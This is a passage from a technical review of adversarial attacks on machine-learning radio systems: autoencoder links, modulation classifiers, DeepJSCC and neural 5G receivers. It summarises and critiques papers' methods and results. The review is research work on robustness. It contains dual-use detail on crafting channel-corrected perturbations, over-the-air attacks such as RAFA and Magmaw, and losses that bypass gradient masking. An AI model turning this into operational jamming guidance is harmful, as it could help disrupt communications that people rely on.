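where r is the received signal, G(m) is the perturbation made from random numbers m, D is the discriminator's score, I gives the decoder's probabilities, and c marks the true message. The first term favours perturbed signals that resemble clean ones, and the second favours decoding errors. The weight λ sets the balance.

Chen and colleagues measure the perturbation relative to the noise instead of the signal and never let it exceed the noise. Their main comparison uses an SNR of 8 dB and a perturbation as strong as the noise, so the PSR is −8 dB. On the channel with only noise, they report that the generator increased the BLER by 119.7%, compared with 72.7% for an attack adapted from the Carlini-Wagner method for images, 65.5% for Sadeghi and Larsson's method, and 49.4% for the original universal perturbation from computer vision. The generator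 also did the most harm on two simulated fading channels, and Gaussian noise did the least.

The percentages are hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues describe the change at the same SNR and perturbation power both as an increase of 119.7%, which is a factor of 2.2, and as 22 dB, which would be a factor of about 160. Doubling the noise would lower the SNR from 8 to 5 dB, and for a code this short that should multiply the BLER by far more than 2.2. The ranking of the methods is therefore more credible than the reported differences between them.

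The generator takes 8.07 milliseconds per perturbation, compared with 30.14 for Sadeghi and Larsson's method, 229.68 for the Carlini-Wagner attack and 308.28 for the computer-vision attack. Chen and colleagues argue that the receiver may decode the signal before a slow attack takes effect. But none of these perturbations depends on the current message, so an attacker can prepare them beforehand. Speed matters more if the attacker has to adapt to a changing channel.

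The abstract's claim that the attack requires no information about the target holds only after training. Training requires the source bits and the decoder's outputs, and adjusting the generator by gradient descent also requires gradients through the decoder. Chen and colleagues call the attack grey-box and acknowledge that a malicious outsider would typically lack this access. Such an outsider would have to train the generator on a substitute link.

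### Searching for errors directly

All of these methods increase a loss, which is expected to cause more errors. The BLER itself has no useful gradient, because the error count doesn't change until a received point crosses a decision boundary. In *Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications*, Ho, Lang and colleagues (2026) select perturbations by the errors they cause and use no gradients for most of the search.

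Their white-box method, PAGA (Physical Attack based on Genetic Algorithm), maintains a population of 100 candidate perturbations. Most are random at first, and a few come from the fast gradient method. In each of 250 rounds, PAGA simulates one transmission of every message with each candidate and counts the failures. To make a new candidate, it copies some numbers from one existing candidate and some from another, averages the two for the numbers in between, and then applies random changes. It discards weak candidates and scales down any that exceed the power limit.

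For four bits in seven complex channel uses and a PSR of −2 dB, PAGA produced a BLER of about 0.2 at moderate Eb/N0, compared with about 0.009 for Gaussian jamming. For three bits in five uses and a PSR of −6 dB, the BLER was about 10⁻³ with PAGA and 10⁻⁵ with Gaussian jamming. PAGA also produced a higher BLER than two gradient attacks, Sadeghi and Larsson's and a 2024 method called RMAEP, by factors of roughly two to six for some of the codes at −2 dB, but the gradient attacks ran much faster. PAGA generally outperformed four standard population-based optimisers when Ho and colleagues allowed them the same number of evaluations.

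Ho and colleagues also checked how much random noise distorts the search. With one noise sample per message, the winning candidate seemed to make 68% of blocks fail, but only 24% failed when they tested it on 16,000 fresh samples. Using ten noise samples per message lowered the apparent rate to 39% and took six times as long, but didn't produce a better perturbation. A study that reported only its search scores could therefore overstate the share of blocks an attack makes fail almost threefold.

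A perturbation designed for one network can also work against others. Ho and colleagues designed one on a fully connected autoencoder and applied it unchanged to four others, at a perturbation-to-signal ratio of −6 dB and an Eb/N0 of 4 dB. The block error rate rose from about 2.5% to between 7.4% and 8.0% on three fully connected variants, and from 2.4% to 8.7% on a convolutional one.

Their black-box method, PAMFGA, exploits this. The attacker knows the number of bits, the number of channel uses and the channel model, but cannot query the target. The attacker trains several substitutes from different random starts, then evolves a single population of perturbations against all of them. PAMFGA scores each candidate on one substitute but lets candidates from different substitutes combine, more often when earlier combinations have improved the attack. Finally, it takes the best perturbation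 for each substitute and extracts their common direction by singular value decomposition, as Sadeghi and Larsson did.

The table gives the BLER that each black-box attack caused in Ho and colleagues' simulations.

| Eb/N0 | Sadeghi and Larsson's attack, 4 substitutes | PAMFGA, 4 substitutes | Sadeghi and Larsson's attack, 10 substitutes | PAMFGA, 10 substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 dB | 0.0958 | 0.0963 | 0.1242 | 0.1243 |
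| 10 dB | 0.0071 | 0.0075 | 0.0259 | 0.0287 |
| 14 dB | 0.0004 | 0.0005 | 0.0077 | 0.0140 |

The evolutionary search makes almost no difference at 4 dB, but it nearly doubles the BLER at 14 dB with ten substitutes. The number of substitutes matters more. At 14 dB, increasing it from four to ten makes the older attack about 19 times as damaging. Increasing it from ten to fourteen adds almost no further damage.

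With 14 substitutes, PAMFGA took 11.3 minutes on an Intel Core i5 PC and produced a BLER of 1.40% at 14 dB. Running PAGA separately on each substitute took 18.8 minutes and produced a BLER of only 0.87%. With one substitute, PAMFGA was slower than PAGA and its attack was slightly weaker. A few minutes of computation matters little with either method, since the attacker prepares the perturbation before transmitting.

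### Are conventional codes more robust?

Sadeghi and Larsson also tested a conventional link that uses BPSK, the Hamming (7,4) code and maximum-likelihood decoding. Without interference, it has roughly the same BLER as the autoencoder. At a PSR of −6 dB, the shifted black-box signal harmed the convolutional autoencoder more than jamming did, but it harmed the Hamming link only about as much as jamming did. The Hamming link also made fewer errors than the autoencoder under jamming. They concluded that the conventional link was more robust to both kinds of interference.

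But they had designed the adversarial signal on an autoencoder, so it wasn't aimed at the Hamming decoder's borders, which lie elsewhere. Without noise, no perturbation with a PSR of −6 dB can make the Hamming decoder fail, even if it is aimed at those borders. Seven BPSK symbols of ±1 have a total energy of 7, the same as the autoencoder's signal. Any two Hamming codewords differ in at least three places, so their signals are at least √(3 × 2²) ≈ 3.46 apart, and the nearest border is 1.73 away. Reaching it takes an energy of 1.73² ≈ 3, but a PSR of −6 dB allows only 1.76.

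With noise, the code is no longer safe. A perfectly aimed perturbation covers 1.33 of the 1.73 needed to cause an error, leaving 0.41. At an Eb/N0 of 8 dB, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.37 in any one direction, so it covers the remaining distance about 14% of the time. Gaussian jamming of equal power, spread over all 14 dimensions, would cause errors in at most about 0.3% of blocks.

That attacker has to know the message. A fixed push towards one such border has its full effect on only two of the sixteen messages, which lowers the average BLER to about 2%. Jamming noise confined to the real parts of the symbols, the only parts BPSK uses, would do about as well. So for this code, most of a fixed push's advantage over ordinary jamming comes from knowing the phase of the signal.

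Other comparisons used an even weaker conventional decoder. *A Robust Adversarial Network-Based End-to-End Communications System With Strong Generalization Ability* (2021) and work by Chen and colleagues compared the autoencoder with hard-decision Hamming decoding. This method rounds each received symbol to a bit before correcting errors, which discards information about how reliable each bit was. Belbasi and Chou (2025) used maximum-likelihood decoding when they tested a more robust training method, but still with BPSK and a Hamming code.

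Evidence on longer codes comes from learned decoders for conventional codes rather than from autoencoder links. Lei, Jalali and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations*, tested two such decoders, ECCT and CrossMPT, on codes of up to 128 bits sent with BPSK. Both are transformers, the type of network behind large language models. For a 49-bit LDPC code at an Eb/N0 of 6 dB, CrossMPT normally failed on one block in 50,000. It failed on one in 640 with a universal perturbation, and on one in 26 with a perturbation tailored to each received signal.

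Perturbations tailored to ECCT also raised the failure rates of other decoders for a 121-bit LDPC code. CrossMPT's failure rate rose from one block in 17,000 to one in 55. The rate for sum-product decoding, a conventional method, rose only from one in 15,000 to one in 10,000.

The power of these attacks is unclear. The formula limits the perturbation's length to a thousandth of the received signal's, which puts its power 60 dB below the signal's, but in the text the limit is a thousandth of the energy, or 30 dB below. Even at 30 dB below, the perturbation is about 200 times weaker than the channel noise. Random noise that weak should barely change the error rate, yet on the 49-bit code such noise made CrossMPT fail about five times as often, so the reported effects should be treated with some caution.

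Lei and colleagues, like Sadeghi and Larsson, tested conventional decoders with signals designed against neural networks. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Unanticipated Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Communication*, designed an attack for the conventional decoder itself and found the learned system more robust, the opposite of the earlier ranking. They compared a DeepJSCC image link with one that compresses the image and protects the bits with an LDPC code. An LDPC decoder passes reliability estimates back and forth between bits and parity checks, and some bits occupy weak spots in this network of checks. Zhang and colleagues identified those bits in advance, then moved each received symbol towards the point where its bits become ambiguous, giving the weak bits ten times the weight. Against DeepJSCC, they used repeated gradient steps.

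They measured the smallest attack power that reduced the received images to a fixed, poor quality. At an SNR of 12 dB, the DeepJSCC link withstood about 14 times as much power as the LDPC link. When they sent channel reports instead of images, the factor was about 16. They argue that the DeepJSCC link is more robust because training with noise makes its decoder smooth, so a small change in the input can cause only a small change in the output. If the decoder can magnify a change by at most a factor of G, raising the squared error from D₀ to D₁ takes an attack energy of at least (√D₁ − √D₀)²/G².

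The comparison favours DeepJSCC because it counts only very poor quality as failure, and DeepJSCC degrades gradually while a conventional link fails abruptly. The factor of 14 also comes from an LDPC code with little redundancy, in which five of every six bits carry data. The attacker also sees the received signal, including noise, before choosing the perturbation, which no real transmitter could do. Even so, the result undermines the claim that conventional codes are inherently safer, because it shows that an attack designed for a conventional decoder can be far more efficient than one adapted from attacks on neural networks.

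### Would longer codes close the gap?

Information theory has a result about an attacker who may send any signal within a power limit but does not know the message, which is also the position of an attacker who sends a universal perturbation. *Relaxing the Gaussian AVC* (2012) restates a theorem by Csiszár and Narayan for this case. If the sender has more power than the attacker, the highest rate at which long codes can be reliable is

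C = ½ log₂(1 + Γ/(Λ + σ²)) bits per real channel use

where Γ is the sender's power, Λ the attacker's and σ² the noise power. This is exactly the rate that would apply if the attacker sent Gaussian noise. If the attacker has at least as much power as the sender, the reliable rate is zero. The theorem concerns errors averaged over all messages. Haddadpour, Jafari Siavoshani and colleagues (2013), in *On AVCs with Quadratic Constraints*, proved that the same rate is possible when every single message has to be reliable, provided the encoder adds some randomness of its own.

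At an SNR of 10 dB and a PSR of −6 dB, the formula gives 0.97 bits per real channel use. Sadeghi and Larsson's link sends four bits in 14 real channel uses, or 0.29 bits per use. A long enough code could therefore run at their rate with as few errors as desired, whatever universal perturbation of that power the attacker chose. The large advantage over jamming that they found thus depends on the short code and on the decoder.

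The theorem guarantees that good codes and decoders exist, but not that training will find them. Lei and colleagues' results suggest that a learned decoder can remain fragile on codes of around 100 bits, even when the same signal barely affects a conventional decoder for the same code. The question is still open for jointly trained links. Sadeghi and Larsson asked how the gap between adversarial and jamming attacks changes with the information rate. Ho and colleagues' largest code has only 64 messages, and they, Sadeghi and Larsson, and Chen and colleagues all tested their attacks only in simulation.

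## What does the radio channel do to such an attack?

Most of the attacks on autoencoder links add the perturbation directly to the received signal, so it arrives exactly as the attacker computed it. When an attacker transmits the perturbation, the channel between the attacker's antenna and the receiver weakens it, rotates its phase and may smear it in time. Most of the evidence on how much this matters comes from attacks on modulation classifiers, which researchers have studied since 2018, at first with no channel and later with simulated ones.

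### How a perturbation changes on its way

Suppose a transmitter sends the QPSK symbol at (0.71, 0.71), where the first number is the I value and the second is the Q value. Noise moves it to (0.3, 0.8) at the receiver, which decides correctly as long as both numbers stay positive. An attacker who knows all this sends a perturbation intended to arrive as (−0.4, 0), at a PSR of −8 dB. If it arrived that way, it would move the point to (−0.1, 0.8), and the negative I value would cause an error.

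If the attacker's path rotates the perturbation by 90 degrees, it arrives as (0, −0.4). The point moves to (0.3, 0.4), and the receiver still decides correctly. If the path rotates it by 180 degrees, the point moves to (0.7, 0.8), almost back to where the transmitter put it, so the attack cancels most of the noise. The part of the perturbation that points toward the border is 0.4 cos φ, where φ is the rotation, and it has to exceed 0.3. The attack therefore works only if φ is within about 41 degrees of zero, which happens 23% of the time if all rotations are equally likely.

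Path loss can also defeat the attack. If the perturbation loses 2.5 dB more along its path than the attacker allowed for, it arrives with a length of 0.3, which is too short to cross the border at any phase.

Multipath changes the shape of a perturbation. If a reflection arrives one symbol after the direct signal with half its amplitude, each received number is the intended one plus half of the one before it. When the attacker's numbers are equal in size, the reflection halves them if their signs alternate and makes them one and a half times as large if their signs are the same. A timing error moves each number onto the wrong symbol, and for the alternating pattern, an error of one symbol reverses the sign of every number. If the attacker's oscillator runs at a slightly different frequency from the receiver's, the phase of the perturbation also rotates steadily.

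An ordinary jammer avoids most of these problems. Gaussian noise that arrives late or rotated in phase is still Gaussian noise, so a jammer mainly has to overcome path loss. An optimised perturbation, however, can lose all of its advantage over jamming as it passes through the channel.

### Classifiers attacked without a separate path

In 2018, Sadeghi and Larsson attacked a classifier that assigns runs of 128 IQ samples to one of eleven modulations. The classifier is a neural network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. For each wrong modulation, they used the fast gradient method to compute a perturbation towards it, and they kept the one that needed the least power. The classifier made many errors, even when the perturbation was weaker than the noise. They added the perturbation to the classifier's input, which *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based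 Wireless Signal Classifiers* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2020) describes as the best case for the attacker.

Flowers and colleagues used the same synthetic dataset and a similar network to measure how much of the effect survives transmission. With direct access to the classifier's input and a PSR of −10 dB, the fast gradient sign method pushed accuracy below the 9% or so expected from random guessing. Gaussian noise needed 8 dB more power to reduce accuracy as much. They also compared classifiers that read 128, 256 or 512 samples at a time. The 512-sample classifier was the most accurate on clean signals but the least accurate once the PSR rose above −15 dB, because a longer input also lets in more of the attacker's energy.

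In a later test, the transmitter that wants to hide its modulation added the perturbation itself, so that the perturbation and signal shared the same path. Noise and errors in the eavesdropper's own processing still reduced the attack's effect. For BPSK at a PSR of −8 dB, an eavesdropper with very little noise misclassified nearly every signal, while one with an SNR of 10 dB classified 20% correctly. In one BPSK example, noise with half the perturbation's power was enough to make the classifier right on average. Noise did not restore correct classification in the 8PSK and 16-QAM examples.

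An error of just 0.1% of the sample rate in the eavesdropper's estimate of the carrier frequency raised accuracy on attacked signals by about 10%. Over 128 samples, that error rotates the signal by 46 degrees. The classifier handled this easily because its training data included errors ten times as large, but the perturbation had been computed for a signal with no frequency error. Starting the 128-sample window four samples late, which is half a symbol, raised accuracy by as much as 20% at a PSR of −12 dB.

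The perturbation that disguises the signal also makes it harder for the cooperating receiver to decode. With BPSK and a PSR of −8 dB, the transmitter needs about 2 dB more power to keep the bit error rate it would have without the perturbation. With 16-QAM and a PSR of −4 dB, the receiver gets 16% of the bits wrong even without noise. Flowers and colleagues ran all these tests in GNU Radio, a signal-processing toolkit, with a simulated channel. A separate attacking transmitter would face the same noise and timing problems, and its signal would also reach the receiver over its own path.

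### Correcting for the attacker's channel

Kim and colleagues model that path. The receiver gets

r = H_t x + H_a δ + n

where x is the transmitted signal, δ the perturbation as it leaves the attacker's antenna, and n the noise. H_t and H_a are diagonal matrices that multiply each sample by the channel coefficient of the transmitter's path and the attacker's path. The attacker's transmitted energy, ‖δ‖², may not exceed a limit P.

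Dividing each element of the desired perturbation by its channel coefficient h restores its shape at the receiver, but it wastes power on the weakest parts of the channel. Kim and colleagues do better by multiplying by the complex conjugate of h, which has the same strength as h and the opposite phase. The reason follows from the fast gradient method. To a first approximation, the perturbation raises the classifier's loss L by the overlap between H_a δ and the gradient ∇L. For a fixed transmitted energy, that overlap is largest when

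δ = √P · H_a*∇L / ‖H_a*∇L‖

where H_a* contains the conjugates. The conjugate cancels the channel's rotation, and the attacker spends most of its power where the channel is strong.

Suppose, for example, that two samples have channel coefficients of 1 and 0.1, both entries of the gradient are 1, and the energy limit is 1. Division sends (0.1, 0.995), which arrives as (0.1, 0.1) and has an overlap of 0.2 with the gradient. The conjugate formula sends (0.995, 0.1), which arrives as (0.995, 0.01) and has an overlap of about 1.0, five times as much.

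Kim and colleagues also try a compromise that minimises the squared distance between the received perturbation and a scaled copy of the desired one. Each element of the transmitted perturbation is proportional to h*p/(|h|² + λ), where p is the desired value and λ is set by the power limit. This is division by h when λ = 0, and it approaches multiplication by the conjugate of h when λ is very large.

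They tested these attacks on the same eleven-modulation classifier at an SNR of 10 dB, with simulated Rayleigh fading, path loss and random shadowing by obstacles. An attack that ignored the channel barely lowered accuracy when the perturbation was weak compared with the noise. Dividing by the channel worked less well than the conjugate formula. The most effective attack for most power levels used the conjugate formula and aimed for any wrong answer, so its direction was unrestricted, whereas an attack aimed at a particular wrong modulation is limited to ten directions.

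These attackers know the exact channel and the exact signal at the receiver. Kim and colleagues then removed this knowledge step by step. An attacker who doesn't know the current signal computes perturbations for a set of collected signals and extracts what those perturbations have in common. The attacker can use principal component analysis, which finds the direction the perturbations share most, or a small variational autoencoder, which is a type of neural network. An attacker who knows only the channel's statistics does the same over many randomly generated channels.

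| Attacker's channel | Current signal | Classifier's weights | Result in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Known | Known | Largest loss of accuracy, with the conjugate formula |
| Exact | Unknown, 40 others collected | Known | Best of the attacks with limited knowledge; at high power, better than dividing by the channel with the signal known |
| Statistics only | Unknown | Known | Clearly weaker |
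| Statistics only | Unknown | Unknown, substitute has the same design | About as weak as with known weights |
| Statistics only | Unknown | Unknown, substitute has one more layer | At high power, about the same as ignoring the channel |

Knowing the channel therefore helped the attacker more than knowing the signal. Averaging over possible channels helps only if those channels have something in common. If every channel phase is equally likely, a fixed perturbation raises the loss as often as it lowers it, and its first-order effect averages to zero.

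Kim and colleagues describe these attacks as over-the-air, but they simulated all the radio channels. They also assumed that the perturbation is synchronised with the signal, so their results don't reflect the effect of timing errors, which Flowers and colleagues found to matter.

### Why an attack on one receiver misses another

A perturbation corrected for one receiver's channel reaches a second receiver through a different channel. The conjugate cancels the rotations on the first path but not the unrelated rotations on the second, so the perturbation shifts the second receiver's signal in more or less random directions. In Kim and colleagues' simulation with two receivers, an attack designed for the first had no effect on the second.

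This protects systems that compare the decisions of several sensors. Kim and colleagues give the example of user authentication with sensors in different places. To attack two receivers with one transmission, the attacker can design a perturbation for each and send a weighted sum. The attacker can also add the two channel-corrected gradients first and then search for a single wrong modulation that both classifiers will output. This joint design caused both classifiers to err more often at every power level tested.

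Equal weights worked best when both channels had the same statistics. When the second channel was stronger on average, the best tested setting gave two thirds of the weight to the weaker channel. The attacker still has to know both channels and split its power between the two receivers. If the channels are unrelated, the two corrected perturbations are almost perpendicular, and each receiver gets about 3 dB less useful power than it would from an attack aimed at it alone.

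### What "Hacking the Waveform" tested

*Hacking the Waveform* (Restuccia, D'Oro and colleagues, 2020) used simulated channels, recorded signals and a radio testbed, and its headline numbers come from different parts of this work. In its jamming attack, the attacker optimises a short sequence of samples over many legitimate signals and transmits it repeatedly, so the attacker does not need to know the current message or align exactly with it. The attacker does need the classifier's weights, and also an estimate of the attacker's channel coefficients, because these appear in the gradient formula.

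The first target was a classifier for 24 modulations, trained on a public dataset of two million examples. Its accuracy was 60% before the attack. With no fading, the jamming sequence cut this to about 20%. Simulated Rayleigh fading with little path loss weakened the attack, but accuracy still fell to about 30%.

A second target model identified 500 Wi-Fi devices from signals that Restuccia and colleagues had recorded from real hardware. In some cases with fading and a high SNR, accuracy on the ten most recognisable devices fell from 70% to 20%. The attacker's channel was again simulated, and software combined it with the recorded signals.

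The workshop version, *Generalized Wireless Adversarial Deep Learning* (2020), reports the same jamming results, so it does not add independent evidence. It covers only attackers who know the weights and has no radio testbed. Both versions define the attack with a limit on the bit error rate, so that the victim does not notice the attack. The workshop version leaves measuring that rate to future work because its datasets are fixed recordings.

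Restuccia and colleagues studied imitation on the longer version's testbed, which has 64 antennas on an office ceiling. A network learned to distinguish five radios of the same model with 59% accuracy. Five other radios then tried to pass as them. They succeeded 20% of the time with their own signals, which is chance level, and only 30% of the time when they replayed recordings of the legitimate radios. Restuccia and colleagues attribute the low success rate of replay to the channel, since a replayed signal has crossed one path to the eavesdropper and another to the receiver. But the replaying radios also add their own hardware traces, and the experiment does not separate the two causes.

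They then trained a filter, FIRNet, that reshapes the attacker's signal before transmission. With 20 adjustable coefficients, it raised the success rate to 97%. FIRNet does not need the classifier's weights, but its training uses the probability that the classifier assigns to each device, which an outsider would not normally see. With the tightest limit on the coefficients, the classifier identified every imitation as the same device. The 97% result used a limit 100 times as loose, and Restuccia and colleagues report that the filter still distorted the signal very little.

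### Fading and the autoencoder link

Fewer studies cover fading on autoencoder links, and some omit fading on the attacker's own path to the receiver, which matters most to the attacker. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested their generator on two fading channels, but their training formula adds the perturbation to a signal that has already passed through the channel, so fading affects the legitimate signal but not the perturbation. Jiang and colleagues do model the attacker's path.

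A universal perturbation on such a link may tolerate some phase errors better than the QPSK example suggests. If a push moves message A across the border into B's region, the reversed push moves B towards A's region, so a rotation of 180 degrees can change which messages fail without greatly changing how many do. A rotation of 90 degrees can reduce the number of failures, because the push may then point along the border instead of across it. For BPSK with a conventional receiver, this rotation would put the whole perturbation into the imaginary part of the signal, which the receiver does not use.

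DeepJSCC decoders give the attacker more freedom because they have no decision boundary that a perturbation must cross. Reversing the sign of a small perturbation reverses the change it makes to the rebuilt image. If the image was close to correct beforehand, both versions add about the same squared error. An attacker who cannot control the phase can therefore still expect to do damage, which may help explain why one of the successful tests with real radios was against DeepJSCC links.

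### Perturbations sent from real radios

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Practical Vulnerabilities of Machine Learning-based Wireless Systems*, built an attacker called RAFA from a Wi-Fi receiver and a software-defined radio that share one antenna. Its main target was FIRE, a neural network that lets a base station predict the channel to a phone from the channel it measures in the other direction. The base station takes that measurement from a public preamble. RAFA transmits during the preamble, so the measurement that the network receives as input is slightly wrong.

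RAFA has no synchronisation with the phone or the base station. It sends copies of its perturbation continuously and models what reaches the base station on subcarrier i as

v_i · e^(jφ) · e^(−j2πf_iΔt) · h_i + g_i

Here v_i is the transmitted value, φ is an unknown phase, Δt is an unknown delay, f_i is the subcarrier's frequency, h_i is the attacker's channel and g_i is noise. In OFDM, a delay appears as a phase shift that grows with frequency. The attacker draws random values for φ, Δt and g_i. It then searches for one perturbation that does harm on average across these values and many recorded phone channels.

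RAFA measures the channel h_i instead of averaging over it. A radio path has the same effect in both directions, a property called reciprocity, so RAFA estimates h_i from the base station's regular broadcasts and corrects for the difference in transmit power. This gives a transmitting attacker the information that the sender's preamble cannot provide.

Liu and colleagues tested RAFA over the air in a 10 by 7 metre laboratory, with a four-antenna Wi-Fi router as the base station and a client at 16 positions. FIRE's predictions normally had an SNR of 17.8 dB. RAFA lowered this by about 4.1 dB and Gaussian noise by 2.1 dB. RAFA also reduced the link's estimated data rate per unit of bandwidth by 27%. A universal perturbation designed without regard to the channel reduced it by 14%, hardly more than the 13% from Gaussian noise. Leaving out the channel estimate weakened RAFA more than leaving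 out the model of timing and phase errors.

The comparison with noise somewhat favours RAFA because Liu and colleagues gave each method the same limit on its largest value instead of the same power. An optimised perturbation can stay near that limit on every subcarrier, while Gaussian noise seldom reaches it, so the noise may have been weaker on average. The comparison with the other universal perturbation is more informative.

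RAFA also depends on laboratory conditions. Computing a perturbation took 13 to 30 seconds, and the attacker and router stayed in place. At 5 GHz, an attacker walking towards the router would cover half a wavelength, enough to reverse the phase, in about 20 milliseconds. Wi-Fi also uses the same frequency in both directions, while FIRE is meant for networks that use different ones. There, the attacker would hear the base station on one frequency but have to transmit on another, where the channel is different.

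The second target was DLoc, a network that locates devices indoors from their Wi-Fi signals. RAFA added 71 centimetres to DLoc's median error of 1.04 metres, while Gaussian noise added 2 centimetres. Liu and colleagues didn't have the robot that had collected DLoc's data, so they used recordings published by its developers. This makes the result weaker evidence of a live attack than the FIRE result.

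In *Magmaw*, Chang, Sun and colleagues (2023) point out that RAFA disturbs only a known preamble, while a DeepJSCC link sends data symbols that the attacker cannot predict. They used software-defined radios to attack such links for images, video, speech and text at a PSR between −20 and −10 dB. Their attacker doesn't know which kind of data is being sent, how the system maps it to symbols and subcarriers, or the channel between sender and receiver. It trains a generator on several substitute links, applying random time shifts and phase rotations so that the perturbations remain harmful when they are misaligned with the signal in time or phase.

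Chang and colleagues found that the attack lowered the peak signal-to-noise ratio of received images, a common measure of image quality, by up to 8.04 dB, which means about six times as much squared error. For video, the loss was up to 8.29 dB. For speech, the squared error was up to 3.9 times as high as under the other attacks they tried. The attack still lowered the ratio by up to 5.88 dB when the images were encrypted, because encryption hides what the symbols mean but does not stop interference from changing them. These figures are maximums, and typical losses would be smaller.

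Research on modulation classifiers has mostly used stored signals. Garuso, Kokalj-Filipovic and Kaasaragadda (2025), in *A look at adversarial attacks on radio waveforms from discrete latent space*, cite Kim and colleagues' work as proof that over-the-air attacks are possible, but consider its assumptions of perfect synchronisation and channel knowledge very difficult for an attacker to meet. Their own results are for clean signals without a channel. *Dual-Domain Constraints* (2025) tests perturbations that hide a signal's modulation on a public dataset, and *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* (2026) tests its defence on stored signals from the dataset that Restuccia and colleagues used. Of these studies, only RAFA and Magmaw sent an optimised perturbation from a separate radio to disturb a live signal. They targeted channel prediction and DeepJSCC, so the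 evidence for attacks on modulation classifiers and on the 16-message autoencoder link still comes from simulation.

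## Are learned 5G receivers and the learned functions around them vulnerable too?

A neural receiver processes an ordinary 5G signal, and a conventional error-correcting decoder then corrects many of the receiver's errors. This design is much closer to real equipment than the 16-message autoencoder links, and it seems to make the receiver harder to attack. In October 2026, Saini and colleagues simulated attacks on two neural receivers. The standard gradient attacks did little more damage than noise because of a flaw in how they calculate their direction. Either of two changes to that calculation made them highly effective.

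### What the network passes to the decoder

One target was the NeuralReceiver from Sionna, an open-source simulator for radio links, with about 4.9 million adjustable parameters. The other was a reduced version of DeepRx with 0.64 million. DeepRx's input, as Soltani, Löhning and Chowdhury (2025) describe it in *VERITAS*, consists of the received symbols, a rough channel estimate and the known pilots. Both networks output a log-likelihood ratio (LLR) for each coded bit:

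ℓ = ln(P(bit = 1) / P(bit = 0))

The sign of ℓ gives the network's estimate of the bit, and its magnitude gives the confidence in that estimate. An LLR of 2 means an 88% probability that the bit is a 1, and an LLR of 10 means 99.995%.

The decoder works on all the LLRs of a block together. In this test, the LDPC code turned 1,392 information bits into 2,784 coded bits. Each of the code's parity checks requires a small group of bits to contain an even number of ones. The decoder uses belief propagation, which revises the LLRs in rounds, ten of them here. In each round, every check works out what the other bits in its group imply about each bit, and the decoder adds this evidence to that bit's LLR. In a check on three bits, two bits with confidences a and b give the third a confidence of

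a ⊞ b = 2 tanh⁻¹(tanh(a/2) · tanh(b/2))

If a is 10 and b is 2, the result is almost exactly 2, because the check is about as reliable as its least certain bit. Lowering a from 10 to 9 changes the result by less than 0.001. Tanh is nearly flat for large inputs, so a change in a bit that is already certain hardly affects the result.

### Why the standard attacks did no better than noise

The obvious way to attack such a receiver is to treat the network and the ten decoding rounds as one long network and follow the gradient of its final error. Saini and colleagues used the cross-entropy of the k decoded bits:

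L_E2E = −(1/k) Σ_j [b_j log σ(ℓ_j) + (1 − b_j) log(1 − σ(ℓ_j))]

Here b_j is the true bit, ℓ_j is the decoder's final LLR, and σ(ℓ) = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)) turns an LLR back into a probability.

Projected gradient descent took 100 steps on this loss and the fast gradient method took one. Both produced almost the same block error rate (BLER) as Gaussian noise of equal power. Up to a perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) of −8 dB, none of the three raised the BLER above its no-attack level. At 0 dB, all three made nearly every block fail.

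A hundred gradient steps should do better than one if the gradient points in a useful direction, so Saini and colleagues measured the gradient's length before any perturbation, averaged over ten channels. For the loss after the decoder, it was about 10⁻⁷ on the NeuralReceiver and 10⁻⁹ on DeepRx, compared with about 10⁻³ on both for a loss calculated before the decoder. They also measured it after each decoding round. On the NeuralReceiver, it fell from 10⁻³ after the first round to 10⁻⁷ after the fifth and then stayed there. DeepRx reached its minimum one round earlier.

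Projected gradient descent rescales every gradient to the same length before taking a step, so a short gradient would not matter by itself. But Saini and colleagues describe these values as the numerical floor of the calculation. At that level, rounding errors can determine much of the gradient's direction, so the attack moves more or less at random. This is gradient masking, which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described in 2018 in defences for image classifiers. Small changes to the input in certain directions still cause errors, but the gradient no longer reveals those directions.

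Saini and colleagues attribute the masking to the flat parts of tanh in the parity checks. The cross-entropy loss probably contributes too. For a correctly decoded bit with confidence ℓ, its slope is 1/(1 + e^ℓ), which is 0.12 at a confidence of 2 but only 10⁻⁷ at 16. Confidence grows with each decoding round, so both causes would produce the same decline, and the measurements do not separate their effects. Using a loss after the decoder that keeps its slope at high confidence would separate them.

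### Two replacement losses

The first replacement adds up the errors after every decoding round instead of using only the last:

L_BP = −(1/n) Σ_i Σ_j [c_j log σ(ℓ_ij) + (1 − c_j) log(1 − σ(ℓ_ij))]

Here c_j is the true value of coded bit j, ℓ_ij is its LLR after round i, and n is the number of coded bits. The early rounds still have usable gradients, so they dominate the sum. Nachmani and colleagues had introduced this kind of loss to train neural decoders, whose gradients vanish in the same way.

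The second replacement ignores the decoder and attacks the LLRs that enter it:

L_LLR = (1/n) Σ_j max(0, m − s_j ℓ_j)

The factor s_j is +1 if the true bit is a 1 and −1 if it is a 0, so s_j ℓ_j is positive whenever the network guesses the bit correctly. Saini and colleagues set the margin m to 2. A correct bit with a confidence of 10 adds nothing to the loss. A correct bit with a confidence of 1.5 adds 0.5, and the slope of the loss stays the same as the attack pushes s_j ℓ_j to zero and below. The attack therefore concentrates on bits that are wrong or nearly wrong.

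With either loss, nearly every block failed at every PSR tested, from −12 to 0 dB, when the perturbation passed through the channel it was designed for. The SNR was about 5 dB, so at a PSR of −12 dB the perturbation had about a fifth of the noise's power. The search also used the exact codeword and noise sample, which the stated threat model does not mention.

Saini and colleagues say their second loss is the first to exploit a decoder's sensitivity to the sign and confidence of the incoming LLRs. But Zhang and colleagues had already attacked conventional LDPC links in March 2026 by reducing the total size of the LLRs before decoding. Their attack does not need the true bits, because it only makes the decoder less certain. Their work suggests that the weakness is not specific to neural receivers. Saini and colleagues did not test a conventional receiver, so their results do not show which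 kind is easier to attack.

### Transfer to unseen channels

The table shows the block error rates when Saini and colleagues applied their perturbations unchanged to new channels.

| Receiver | PSR | Loss over all decoding rounds | Loss before the decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralReceiver | −12 dB | 0.00014 | 0.23 |
| NeuralReceiver | −4 dB | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| DeepRx | −12 dB | 0.000014 | 0.030 |
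| DeepRx | −4 dB | 0.54 | 0.72 |

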